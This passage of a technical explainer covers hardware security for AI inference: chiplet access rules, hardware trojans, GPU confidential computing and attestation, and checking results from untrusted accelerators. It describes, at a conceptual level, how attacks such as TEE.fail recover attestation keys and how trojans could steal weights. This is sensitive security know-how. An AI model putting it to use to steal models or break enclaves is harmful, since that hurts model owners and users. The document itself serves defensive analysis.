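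None of these programs is a modern AI workload. A language model reads most of its weights from memory for every token, so it might behave more like sphinx3 than like the average program. But a GPU fetches large blocks in a predictable order and can work on other data while it waits, so a short delay on each request might matter little.

The simulated interposer would have a much bigger problem with bandwidth. A 64-bit link at 250 megahertz carries at most 2 gigabytes per second, or 8 for all four memory controllers. At that speed, reading 70 gigabytes of weights would take almost nine seconds per token. One modern HBM stack can deliver more than a terabyte per second. A designer would need a far faster interposer, or could keep the direct wires between the GPU and its memory and check only the requests from other chiplets. The second option would be cheaper, but the interposer would no longer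 control what the GPU reads.

Williams and colleagues report that the secure design uses 3.2 percent less power and 18.5 percent less silicon than an unsecured design with a passive interposer. These figures come from a separate physical-design study, with chiplets on a process such as 28 nanometres and the interposer on one such as 65. The area saving comes from moving the network and voltage regulators from the chiplets into the interposer, while the security circuits themselves add area. Measuring the power and area that security adds would require comparing active interposers with and without the checks.

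The group that designed the coherence attacks also designed the checkers and the tests, and no other group appears to have published a test of the checkers. Aghanoury and colleagues, an independent group from UCLA and Intel Labs, studied the cost and speed of security chiplets but did not study whether an interposer can stop a trojan.

### What a rule cannot forbid

Access rules work best for components that have no need to see the model. In a package with an accelerator, a CPU and a network chiplet, a designer might set these permissions once the model has loaded:

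| Chiplet | Weights | Prompts and answers | Network buffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | read | read and write | none |
| CPU | none | read and write | read and write |
| Network | none | none | read and write |

A trojan in the network chiplet could no longer request the weights. It could still copy or alter data passing through the network buffers, but the CPU can encrypt that data first.

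An accelerator can't run a model without reading the weights and prompts, so access rules have to allow those reads. A rule that lets the accelerator fetch a weight for a calculation also lets it fetch that weight to steal it.

The rules would still make the theft harder. Because the accelerator can't write to the network buffers, a trojan in the accelerator would have to put the weights in the region for answers and rely on something else, such as a malicious program on the CPU, to send them out. The trojan could also hide data in the answers themselves, which the CPU would forward as usual.

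The read-only permission also prevents the accelerator from overwriting the stored weights, but it does not protect the results. The trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built replaced weights after they had left memory, so a checker would have received only ordinary read requests. A checker also cannot stop a trojan in an HBM stack, because the trojan is on the memory side of the checker and can read or change the data without sending a request.

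### Who makes the interposer and who writes the rules

An older process would let a trusted domestic factory make the interposer, and would also make inspection easier because microscopes can resolve the circuits more clearly. But in the physical-design study, logic fills only 2.68 percent of the interposer, which would leave a dishonest manufacturer plenty of room to add gates. A trojan there would be worse than one in a chiplet, because all the traffic passes through the interposer and the other components rely on it.

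This defence would require companies to divide the work of building AI accelerators differently from how they do today. TSMC makes and packages the GPU dies for Nvidia's Rubin. Nvidia would have to bring in a second manufacturer and redesign the package around an active interposer, and the two manufacturers' parts would have to fit together at very fine tolerances. Both 2026 reviews treat the separate, trusted factory as realistic, but neither names a company that would do the work.

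Trusted software must also write the rules. Chacon and colleagues assume that a secure operating system runs on the interposer, but say that designing it is beyond the scope of their work. When a program needs memory, the ordinary operating system requests it from the secure one, which updates the permissions and then hands over the memory. But the ordinary system runs on an untrusted chiplet, and it could request that the accelerator's weights be shared with the network chiplet. Unless the secure system has an independent way to detect that such a request is improper, it could itself become a confused deputy.

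The rules are also hard to keep consistent. Hoffmann's *Pitfalls for Security Isolation in Multi-CPU Systems* lists inconsistent protection settings as one of four ways isolation can fail when several processors share a system. In the interposer, a permission change has to reach all twelve copies of the table. If one copy still allowed access to a region after the region's contents had changed, a trojan could use the outdated permission.

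Smaller regions allow more precise permissions but require larger tables. With 256 gigabytes of memory, 64 regions would each cover 4 gigabytes, far more than most shared buffers need. Regions of 64 megabytes would require 4,096 entries, or 8 kilobytes per table for eight chiplets. That is still small, but Chacon and colleagues warn that larger tables can take longer to search. The vendors in the accelerator study had a similar choice between precise permissions and speed, and Danduri's slides show a possible result of choosing speed.

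Knechtel and colleagues suggest, as future research, that AI models might write the rules from a description of the system and the permissions the operating system requests. Someone would still have to check the rules, because the hardware would enforce any mistakes in them.

Such an interposer would also have to support a common link to work with chiplets from different vendors. The leading candidate is Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe), which can carry several protocols, including PCIe and Compute Express Link. Williams and colleagues leave support for UCIe to future work. Chacon and colleagues argue that their checks could extend to PCIe, because it also identifies targets by memory address, but the checker would have to parse the message format of every protocol the chiplets used.

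Speed may also be an obstacle. The first version of UCIe allowed up to 32 billion transfers per second on each wire, which a circuit on a 65-nanometre process might struggle to receive. Vendors may also want to encrypt the link between two chiplets. A checker in the middle could not read a message's address or type without the key, so the chiplets would have to share the key with the interposer or give up the checks.

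## Encryption and attestation when the chip itself is suspect

Access rules cannot stop a malicious memory stack or a probe on a wire from reading data, but encryption makes the data useless to anyone without the key. Cloud companies combine access rules and encryption in confidential computing, which means running a customer's software in a trusted execution environment.

### Following the weights

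Suppose a company rents a server and loads its model onto an Nvidia H100, a GPU from the Hopper generation. Nvidia keeps much of the design secret, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it from patents, open-source drivers and experiments. A typical deployment would work like this:

1. The company stores the weights on an encrypted disk. It gives the key to its confidential virtual machine on the CPU after checking that machine through attestation.
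2. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside the CPU. When they go out to the CPU's memory, a circuit in the memory controller encrypts them with a temporary key that belongs to that virtual machine.
3. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. The virtual machine therefore encrypts the weights again, with a key it shares with the GPU, and puts them in a shared area called a bounce buffer.
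4. The GPU fetches them over the PCIe link, decrypts them and stores them in a protected region of its HBM. A firewall stops the CPU from reading that region.
5. The arithmetic units read the decrypted weights for every token.

| Where the weights are | Form | Who holds the key | Who could still read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | Encrypted | The company and its virtual machine | Nobody without the key |
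| CPU memory | Encrypted | The CPU | The CPU's maker |
| Inside the CPU | Plain | No key needed | The CPU's maker |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe link | Encrypted | The virtual machine and the GPU | The makers of the CPU and GPU |
| H100's HBM | Plain | No key needed | The HBM supplier and the GPU's maker |
| Links between Hopper GPUs | Plain | No key needed | Anyone who can tap the link |
| Links between Blackwell GPUs | Encrypted | The GPUs | The GPU's maker |
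| Inside the GPU | Plain | No key needed | The GPU's maker |

"Maker" includes the designer, the foundry and anyone else who could add a trojan to that chip. The last column omits the cloud operator because the design is meant to keep the operator out at every step, although an operator who tapped the links between Hopper GPUs could read that traffic. A supplier of the CPU's memory sees encrypted data, along with addresses that may leak text.

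### Following a prompt

A prompt leaves the user's device encrypted with TLS, the protocol that secure websites use. If the confidential virtual machine holds the TLS key, the operator sees only encrypted text. If a web server outside the virtual machine decrypts the prompt first, the operator can read it there, whatever protections the GPU has.

Inside the virtual machine, the prompt has the same protection as the weights. It is encrypted in the CPU's memory and on the PCIe link, but not in the H100's HBM, which also holds the conversation's intermediate results unencrypted. The answer returns by the same route.

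The user may also want to hide the prompt from the model's owner, whom Banerjee and colleagues treat as a separate party from the hardware manufacturer and the cloud operator. The owner normally chooses the software in the virtual machine, and the encryption doesn't stop that software from saving every prompt. The user would need to see the software's code and check that the virtual machine is running it.

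Encryption also leaves some activity visible. Gu and colleagues found that the CPU's command messages to the GPU have encrypted contents but mostly readable labels. An attacker who controls the host could change some of those labels to repeat, reorder or skip commands. How long certain transfers took also revealed something about their size. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia.

### Is the high-bandwidth memory encrypted?

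*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's engineers considered memory inside the package safe from common physical tools. Gu and colleagues put HBM probing out of scope because an attacker would have to open the package and would probably destroy the chip. Neither argument applies to a trojan in the HBM's base die, which is inside the package from the start.

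Sources conflict on whether Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts its HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* states that the B100 does, but did not test one. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) describe encrypted links between GPUs as an advance over Hopper but do not mention encrypted HBM. Nvidia's release notes (2025) state that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with its memory chips outside the GPU package, encrypts traffic to that memory, but they make no such claim for the B200, which uses HBM.

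This suggests but does not prove that Nvidia encrypts memory traffic where someone could easily attach a probe and leaves HBM unencrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights as "protected" in GPU memory, which could mean encrypted or only behind the firewall.

Nvidia says its Rubin platform will provide the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Vera Rubin NVL72 system puts 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them in one security domain. That domain could still contain unencrypted HBM, so a customer worried about a memory supplier would have to ask Nvidia whether the HBM is encrypted.

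### How two chips agree on a key

Before the virtual machine can send anything secret to the GPU, the two must set up a shared key using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices. The requester (the GPU's driver in the virtual machine) and the responder (in the GPU) first agree on a protocol version and a set of algorithms. The GPU then sends its certificates and proves its identity by signing a fresh random number.

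The key itself comes from a Diffie–Hellman exchange. With toy numbers, both sides publicly agree on 5 and 23. The driver picks a secret 3 and sends the remainder of 5³ divided by 23, which is 10. The GPU picks a secret 7 and sends the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17. Each then raises the number it received to its own secret power:

17³ mod 23 = 14

10⁷ mod 23 = 14

Both sides now have the same secret, 14, which never crossed the link. With numbers of realistic size, an eavesdropper can't feasibly calculate the secret. The GPU's signature stops someone in the middle from substituting their own numbers. On an H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from the shared secret, for different parts of the GPU and directions of data transfer.

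Each message then goes through AES-GCM, a form of AES that also detects changes. It combines the key with a counter that increases after every message, so the same prompt sent twice encrypts differently each time. It also adds a tag calculated from the key, the counter and the encrypted message. If an attacker alters a message, or resends message 7 when the receiver expects message 8, the tag doesn't match and the receiver rejects the message.

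The two sides must never reuse a counter value with the same key, so they need a new key before the counter runs out. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia's software can replace keys automatically. But Nvidia's release notes from the same month list key replacement as unsupported on Blackwell and in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, where running out of counter values crashes the application.

### Encrypting PCIe and UCIe

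Bounce buffers need extra copying, and the CPU has to do the encryption. When Nvidia introduced the system, this limited transfers to about 4 gigabytes per second, so 70 gigabytes of weights would take about 18 seconds to load. The limit matters much less for prompts because they are small.

PCIe has a faster option called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), in which hardware at each end of the link encrypts the traffic. A companion protocol, TDISP, lets a virtual machine accept a device into its trusted environment and exchange data with it directly. Both the CPU and the GPU must support this. In August 2025 Nertney and Mandakolathur described it as a future alternative to bounce buffers for Blackwell.

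With bounce buffers, the CPU lets the GPU read only memory that the virtual machine has marked as shared. If TDISP gives the GPU direct access to private memory, a trojan in the GPU could reach any of that memory the virtual machine has opened.

Chiplets that send PCIe or Compute Express Link traffic over UCIe could in principle use those protocols' encryption. A vendor that runs its own protocol over UCIe would have to supply its own encryption. Encrypting the link between two chiplets would stop a malicious interposer from reading the data, but not a malicious chiplet at either end, because both chiplets hold the key.

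### Attestation step by step

The SPDM exchange gives the virtual machine a private line to a GPU, but the company also needs to know whether the GPU is genuine and what firmware it is running. Gu and colleagues describe the check on an H100:

1. **Device key.** During manufacture, each GPU receives a unique secret key burned into tiny fuses on the chip.
2. **Certificate.** Nvidia signs a certificate for the matching public key. The verifier, a program that checks the GPU's evidence, follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so a compromised driver can't supply a false one, and asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked.
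3. **Measurements.** The GPU calculates hashes, short fingerprints that change if the underlying data change, of components such as its firmware and configuration. The report has room for 64 of them.
4. **Signature.** The GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and certain firmware measurements, and signs the report with it. One of the certificates in the chain connects this key to the device key.
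5. **Decision.** The verifier compares each measurement with reference values that Nvidia publishes. If one differs, it rejects the GPU. If everything matches, the user can allow the GPU to start work.

The CPU's own attestation covers the software loaded in the virtual machine. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a remote customer checks both reports together.

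If someone replaced the GPU's firmware, the new firmware's hash wouldn't match the reference value. A counterfeit GPU would lack a key that Nvidia had certified. Attestation therefore works well against tampering by a distributor or data-centre employee who can't alter the original chip.

### Why a genuine chip can still contain a trojan

Now suppose a foundry changes the masks for a GPU so that every chip contains a trojan. Each chip still receives its own device key, and Nvidia, unaware of the trojan, certifies it. The chips run the correct firmware. The report they produce is essentially

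report = Sign(attestation key; hash(firmware), hash(configuration), random number)

and nothing in it depends on how the transistors are connected. A clean chip and an altered one would give the same measurements, and the verifier would accept both. Checking more firmware wouldn't help. A GPU can hash data it has stored, but it can't inspect its own circuits in this way.

Nertney and Mandakolathur's claim that attestation can confirm hardware vendors "did the right thing" is too strong if it covers the chip's circuits, because the vendor supplies the key, certificate and reference values as well as the chip. A trojan in the root of trust could be even worse, because it might copy the device key or sign a false report. A trojan could also steal an encryption key, as Das and colleagues' trojan did.

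The certificate identifies the GPU but doesn't necessarily cover everything in its package. If an HBM supplier altered a base die, the GPU would still have the right key and firmware.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies how rival countries could check each other's use of AI chips. It lists untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for relying on the chips' security features. One research task it proposes is determining whether a scanned chip layout matches the code that describes its design. If researchers solved this, inspectors could scan a sample of chips and use attestation to show that others had the same official identity. However, a foundry could still have altered only some of the chips.

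A chip can also get its identity from a physical unclonable function (PUF), which uses small, random differences between chips that the manufacturer can't control. In one type, the chip reads a block of memory cells just after power-on, before anything has written to them. Slight imbalances make most cells settle on the same value at every power-on, but the pattern differs from chip to chip.

Suppose a physical unclonable function (PUF) on a chip produces 256 bits. Two readings of the same chip might differ in 10 bits because of noise, while readings of two different chips would differ in about 128. Error correction removes the noise and turns the pattern into a stable key. The chip doesn't have to store that key while it is off, and a counterfeiter would struggle to copy it. A PUF can show that a chiplet is the same one the manufacturer tested, but it can't show that the design was free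 of trojans. A trojan in the design would already be there when the manufacturer first recorded the chip's identity, and it might read the key once the chip had reconstructed it.

### Breaking the processor's promises

Attestation is also less reliable if an attacker can extract the keys that sign the reports. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracted such keys from fully updated servers. The attacker needs physical access to connect a device between the CPU and its DDR5 memory. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). An earlier estimate for similar equipment was about $170,000.

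TEE.fail exploits the fact that the CPU's memory encryption, unlike link encryption, has no counter that changes with each write, so writing the same value to the same address produces the same encrypted data. If a signing program repeatedly writes one of two values to an address, depending on a secret bit, an attacker watching the encrypted data can tell when the bit repeats. With enough of these observations, the attacker can reconstruct the signing key.

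Researchers extracted keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an attack took about 15 minutes. The researchers also forged an Intel attestation report with nonsensical measurements, and the verification system gave it the highest trust level.

Researchers also undermined Nvidia's system without breaking the GPU's own key. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that Nvidia's attestation reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine, so an attacker can present a valid report borrowed from a real GPU alongside a forged CPU report. SecurityWeek reported that this makes it possible to run AI workloads without any protection. A customer would think the prompts and weights were protected when the operator could read them.

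Intel and AMD replied that their products do not promise to stop physical attacks of this kind, and Intel did not give the flaw an entry in the public vulnerability catalogue. No one was known to have used the attack outside the laboratory. The companies' position depends on the machine being in a guarded building, but ordinary attestation does not show a customer where it is.

A trojan in a memory module would also weaken that assumption. It would have access to the same encrypted data as the researchers' device, and because it would arrive inside the module, nobody would have to enter the building to install it. It would still need to store or transmit enough data for someone to reconstruct the keys. This is an inference from TEE.fail, which used a separate device and unaltered memory.

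Vendors have not changed their position on physical attacks. In September 2026, The Hacker News reported DDRop, another attack on both TDX and SEV-SNP. That month, AMD said that a physical fault attack on DDR5 servers, probably DDRop, was outside its threat model and that it did not plan to release mitigations.

Other attacks need no physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD's Epyc server processors. An attacker who controls the cloud host's software exploits the way AMD's interconnect, Infinity Fabric, sets up its memory routes at startup. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack succeeded every time, gave the host full read and write access to a virtual machine's protected memory, and let it forge the virtual machine's attestation reports.

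Another attack, *BreakFAST* (2026), changes settings on the same interconnect to make AMD's security processor write to sensitive memory on the attacker's behalf. This is a confused deputy attack on the system's root of trust. Both attacks used unaltered chips. They matter for chiplets because they show that a processor can encrypt its memory and still fail to protect the data if an attacker controls how requests travel inside the package. A trojan in the interconnect might have similar control.

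AMD does patch attacks that fall within its threat model. Two such attacks, Mior and Skyfall, require control of the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, and Mior also requires control of the server's startup firmware. AMD listed processor updates for both dated August 12, 2026, and planned to give server makers further firmware in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Researchers disclosed StackWarp, an attack on the integrity of confidential virtual machines, in January 2026, and AMD told SecurityWeek that server patches had been available since July 2025.

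### AMD's protection die

AMD's Versal TR chips, announced in November 2026, address a different kind of physical attack, made through the back of the chip. Most high-performance chips sit face down in their packages, with bare silicon on top. Silicon lets near-infrared light through, so an attacker who removes the lid and thins the silicon can watch transistors switch or use a laser to cause errors. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes how AMD bonds a second die over the whole back of the main one. Sensors in the second die look for tampering, and the chip will not start if someone removes that die.

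AMD also mentions a "cryptographic binding" between the two dies but does not explain it. TechRadar infers that each protection die works only with its own main die, which would stop an attacker from fitting a replacement. The chips have better detectors for voltage glitches, which attackers use to make a processor skip a security check.

This protection applies only after manufacture. If the main die left the foundry with a trojan, the protection die would shield the altered circuit just as it would a clean one. It would also give suppliers another component to compromise, and it could make independent inspection harder, because laboratories often photograph a chip's transistors from the back, which the protection die would cover. Laboratories could still remove it from a sample chip, since the sample doesn't need to work afterward.

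The protection die would not have stopped TEE.fail either, because the attacker reads the wires between the processor and its memory without opening the processor. AMD offers the die on three adaptive chips for uses such as defence and industrial equipment, not on Epyc processors, and has not changed Epyc's threat model. AMD says that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection covers only specified attack methods. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, so outside laboratories cannot test the protection before then.

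## Checking results and hiding data from an untrusted accelerator

Attestation can't show whether a genuine accelerator contains a trojan, and the accelerator has to decrypt data before computing on it. An owner who can't rule out a trojan can still use the chip for heavy arithmetic if a smaller, trusted processor disguises the inputs and checks the results. This is practical because matrix products, which make up most of the work, take much less computation to check than to calculate.

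### Freivalds' check

Suppose the trusted processor needs the product of two matrices, A and B, and the accelerator returns C. In 1977 Rusins Freivalds published a quick way to test whether AB = C. The processor picks a random vector r, calculates Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. If C is correct, the two always match.

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 4,096³, or about 68.7 billion, multiplications. One check of the result requires three matrix-vector products, which together take 3 × 4,096², or about 50 million, multiplications.

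The check can miss an error. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the accelerator returns 23 in place of 22. If r contains only 0s and 1s, there are four possibilities:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
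| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (23, 50) | error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (42, 93) | error found |

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a short argument that a wrong product passes a check at most half the time. Let D = AB − C, and suppose D has a non-zero entry in row j and column k. Switching the kth entry of r between 0 and 1 changes the jth entry of Dr, so that entry can't be zero for both values. A wrong product passes 20 independent checks with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or less than one in a million. The 20 checks take about 1.5 percent as many multiplications as the product itself.

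Drawing the random numbers from a wider range makes each check more reliable. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) drew each number from about a million values, so a single check was about as reliable as 20 checks using only 0s and 1s.

The checks are slower than expected from the number of multiplications, because GPUs are inefficient at multiplying a matrix by a single vector. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), ten checks run one after another added 3 to 12 percent to the running time even for matrices at least 16,384 wide, where the multiplications alone would add about 0.2 percent. Combining the ten vectors into one matrix made the checks six to seven times faster on an H100.

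The accelerator must not have access to the vector r before it returns the claimed product C. If r were (1, 1) and a trojan could read it, the trojan could add 1 to one entry of C and subtract 1 from the next entry in the same row, and the two errors would cancel. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore has the checker freeze C before drawing r.

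A rare trigger doesn't help the attacker if the processor checks every product, because the check can catch a wrong result without anyone finding the trigger. Sharing a foundry is also less of a problem here than when two chips repeat the same calculation. The checker and the accelerator multiply different numbers, so a fault in a shared design block is unlikely to produce matching errors. But a trojan in the checker could reveal r or make the checker accept every result.

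### The trouble with rounding

The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but AI chips normally use floating-point numbers and round the result of each step. If a chip kept only three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. Freivalds' check adds the same products in a different order, so A(Br) and Cr can differ slightly even when the accelerator works correctly.

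One solution is to accept small differences. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) uses random vectors from a normal distribution and sets the tolerance from runs on honest GPUs. But a trojan can then introduce any error smaller than the tolerance. If the model's two most likely next tokens had nearly equal scores, a small error might swap their order.

Tramèr and Boneh used whole numbers instead, multiplying each input and weight by 256 and rounding the result, so 0.73 became 187. They did the checks modulo 16,777,213, a prime larger than any value in the networks they tested. This arithmetic is exact, so any mismatch is a real error. The conversion reduced accuracy by less than 0.5 percent.

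### Masking the input

The trusted processor can also hide the input X by adding a random mask R. The accelerator multiplies the masked input by the weights W, and the processor subtracts a term it calculated in advance:

W(X + R) − WR = WX

In a small example, the weight W is 3, the input is 5, the mask R is 9, and all arithmetic is modulo 11. The processor adds the mask to the input and sends the result, 5 + 9 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11. The accelerator multiplies this by the weight and returns 3 × 3 = 9. The processor has already calculated WR = 3 × 9 = 27, which is 5 modulo 11, so it subtracts 5 from 9 and gets 4. This is correct because 3 × 5 = 15, which is also 4 modulo 11.

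If every mask is equally likely, every masked value is equally likely whatever the input, so the masked value reveals nothing about X to the accelerator. The processor must use each mask only once, because if two inputs were masked with the same R, a trojan could subtract one masked value from the other to get the difference between the original inputs.

Masking also interferes with triggers that depend on specific input values. If an attacker sent a prompt meant to set off such a trojan, the accelerator would receive random-looking numbers instead of those values. A trojan triggered by the number of operations performed would still activate.

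The main drawback is that calculating WR takes as much work as calculating WX. The trusted processor can calculate WR while the system is idle, but masking doesn't reduce its total work. Masking also fails for non-linear functions such as ReLU. With an input of −2 and a mask of 5, the masked value is 3. ReLU leaves both 3 and 5 unchanged, so subtracting them gives −2 instead of the correct 0. The trusted processor therefore has to remove the mask after each linear layer, calculate ReLU itself and mask the result again.

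### Slalom

Slalom was the first system to combine Freivalds' check with this kind of masking for neural networks. The trusted part ran in an Intel SGX enclave (a trusted execution environment for a single program) on a desktop CPU. An Nvidia TITAN XP GPU computed the linear layers.

Tramèr and Boneh also made the check faster for a single input. When a network multiplies one vector by a weight matrix, an ordinary Freivalds' check takes as much work as the multiplication. But the weights don't change, so the enclave can multiply them by a secret random vector s in advance. To check that y = xW, it then only compares y · s with x · (Ws). For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, this check takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million.

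On the image network VGG16, Slalom processed images 20.3 times as fast as the enclave alone with checking only, and 10.7 times as fast with both checking and masking. On the smaller MobileNet, it was 3.6 to 6.4 times as fast with checking only and 4.1 times as fast with both. For a 50-layer network, a wrong result had less than a one in 22 billion chance of passing the enclave's checks.

The enclave is a weak baseline for Slalom because it had only 128 megabytes of protected memory, far less than VGG16 needed, which made running the network there especially slow. Tramèr and Boneh estimated that an unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave. By that estimate, Slalom ran VGG16 at no more than about 40 percent of the GPU's speed with checking alone and no more than about 20 percent with both checking and masking. These figures exclude the time needed to prepare the masks.

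### Systems that followed

In *Slalom at the Carnival*, Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues tried to reduce the preparation by deriving masks from public information. According to *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), one version of this scheme can leak information about the input, and Slalom's reusable secret vector gradually leaks as the system checks more results.

Several later systems apply masking or similar methods to language models. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) masks the input to the weight multiplications much as Slalom does. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) mixes each batch of intermediate results with a fresh secret transformation, but sends only three of the multiplications in each attention layer to the GPU. *SpliTEE* (2026) assumes the GPU calculates everything as instructed, so it does not protect against a trojan that changes results.

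Maverick checks results and can also hide inputs. If an accelerator returns 10,000 numbers and one is wrong, checking 100 at random would find the error only 1 percent of the time. Maverick first applies an error-correcting code, which spreads any error over a large share of the coded values. If that share were a fifth, checking 100 random positions would miss the error with probability 0.8¹⁰⁰, about one in five billion. The server can prepare coded weights once for everyone, and they contain no secret that could leak.

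In the mode that only checks results, a laptop generated 7 to 15 tokens per second with the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, and a desktop with a 16-gigabyte GPU generated 24 to 33. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the two computers were 81 to 270 times faster than when they ran the model on their own. This comparison is again a favorable one, because the model didn't fit in either computer's memory. The accelerator does almost no extra work, and converting to whole numbers worsened the models' predictions by at most 0.2 percent on a standard measure.

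Hiding the input takes a round of communication for each multiplication, so the trusted and untrusted processors need to be close together. Merbaum and colleagues tested input hiding with a 72-billion-parameter model on two H200 GPUs, treating one as trusted. The trusted side spent 19 to 27 milliseconds on each token, not counting the preparation of masks. This arrangement protects against a dishonest operator, but it doesn't help if the foundry put the same trojan in both GPUs.

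### Hiding the weights

An accelerator needs W to calculate W(X + R), so masking leaves the weights exposed to a trojan in the accelerator or its memory. This doesn't matter for a model that anyone can download, but a company that keeps its model secret could lose a valuable asset.

The trusted processor could transform the weights before sending them to the accelerator, then undo the effect on the results. ArrowCloak does this, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports an attack that breaks it using structure the transformation leaves in the weights. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* calls fixed permutations of weights or intermediate results fragile, because an attacker who knows the underlying model can undo them by comparing many runs.

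Merbaum and colleagues describe a system called MOSAIC that hides both the input and the model from untrusted GPUs. It adds noise to the results but doesn't check them, so a trojan could still change the model's answers. In their comparison, another system, Maverick, generated tokens 10 to 12 times faster with one untrusted GPU than MOSAIC did with three, but Maverick doesn't hide the weights.

A system can also split each weight between two accelerators. With arithmetic modulo 11, a weight of 3 could become 9 on one chip and 5 on the other, because 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 3. Each chip multiplies its share by the masked input, and the trusted processor adds the results. Neither chip receives the real weight, but together the accelerators do twice as much work. *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* applies a related idea, using trusted execution environments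 from different vendors so that the data stay confidential if an attacker compromises one of them. However, a foundry that made both chips could combine what their trojans collected.

### Recomputation and spot checks

A simpler way to check a result is to calculate it again on another supplier's chip. This at least doubles the cost of inference. If the processor compares every answer, it will detect a trojan in only one of the chips, however rarely the trojan activates. It will miss a trojan that makes both chips give the same wrong answer. Such a trojan could come from a shared foundry or licensed design block. Nobody appears to have measured how well recomputation across suppliers works as a defence against trojans.

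Rounding differences between chips make their results harder to compare. *TOPLOC* condenses a model's intermediate results into short fingerprints that tolerate these differences. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and a checker can validate an answer much faster than the model produced it. In tests, it detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. MATS, a research training programme, lists a similar method that detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from two output tokens.

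Those tests involved changes that affect the whole calculation, but HAMLOCK changes only the final scores, and only when its trigger is present. The checker processes the answer that the first chip gave, so its intermediate results could match the first chip's even if a trojan had forced one of the tokens. The checker would also need to confirm that the model would have chosen each token.

Spot checks repeat only a sample of the work, so checking 5 percent of answers adds about 5 percent to the computation. If a trojan fires 59 times, the chance of checking at least one affected answer is 95 percent, but if it fires once, the chance is only 5 percent. Spot checks therefore work badly against a trojan that targets one payment or one person. If the chip that repeats the work has the same trojan, a wrong answer may pass even when it is checked.

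*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) samples parts of a model instead of whole answers, and applies this method to models from GPT-2 to one with 70 billion parameters. If a trojan changed one of a model's 80 layers, a checker that chose 8 layers at random would have a one in ten chance of including the changed one. The system must commit to its results before the checker chooses, because otherwise a trojan could behave correctly in just the sampled layers.

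### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets someone confirm, without rerunning the model, that a particular model produced an answer. Software converts the calculation into a very large set of equations, and a false answer would violate at least one of them. The accelerator has to do much more work to produce the proof, but an ordinary CPU can check it.

Early systems handled small models. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, the system that Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, designed needs about 22 seconds on a CPU to prove an inference with GPT-2. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes as a prototype. The figures for Sable's proof size and checking time are for 4,096 tokens:

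| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters (about 17 billion active per token) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Time compared with inference | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times as long |
| Proof size | 19 megabytes | 141 megabytes |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads | 19 seconds on one CPU core |

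The overheads aren't directly comparable because Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used inference engine, while Solberg compared Sable with a purpose-built engine for whole-number arithmetic. An ordinary 8-bit engine processed a 4,096-token prompt in 0.46 seconds on the same type of GPU, about 200 times faster than Sable's 92.5-second proof. Both systems are still much faster than their predecessors. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model.

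Rounding is also a problem here because both systems prove a whole-number version of the model, which the service has to run. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 1.4 percentage points lower than the original on a general knowledge test. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, for FlashProve, none of 192 answers from ordinary floating-point inference matched the whole-number model's top choice at every token.

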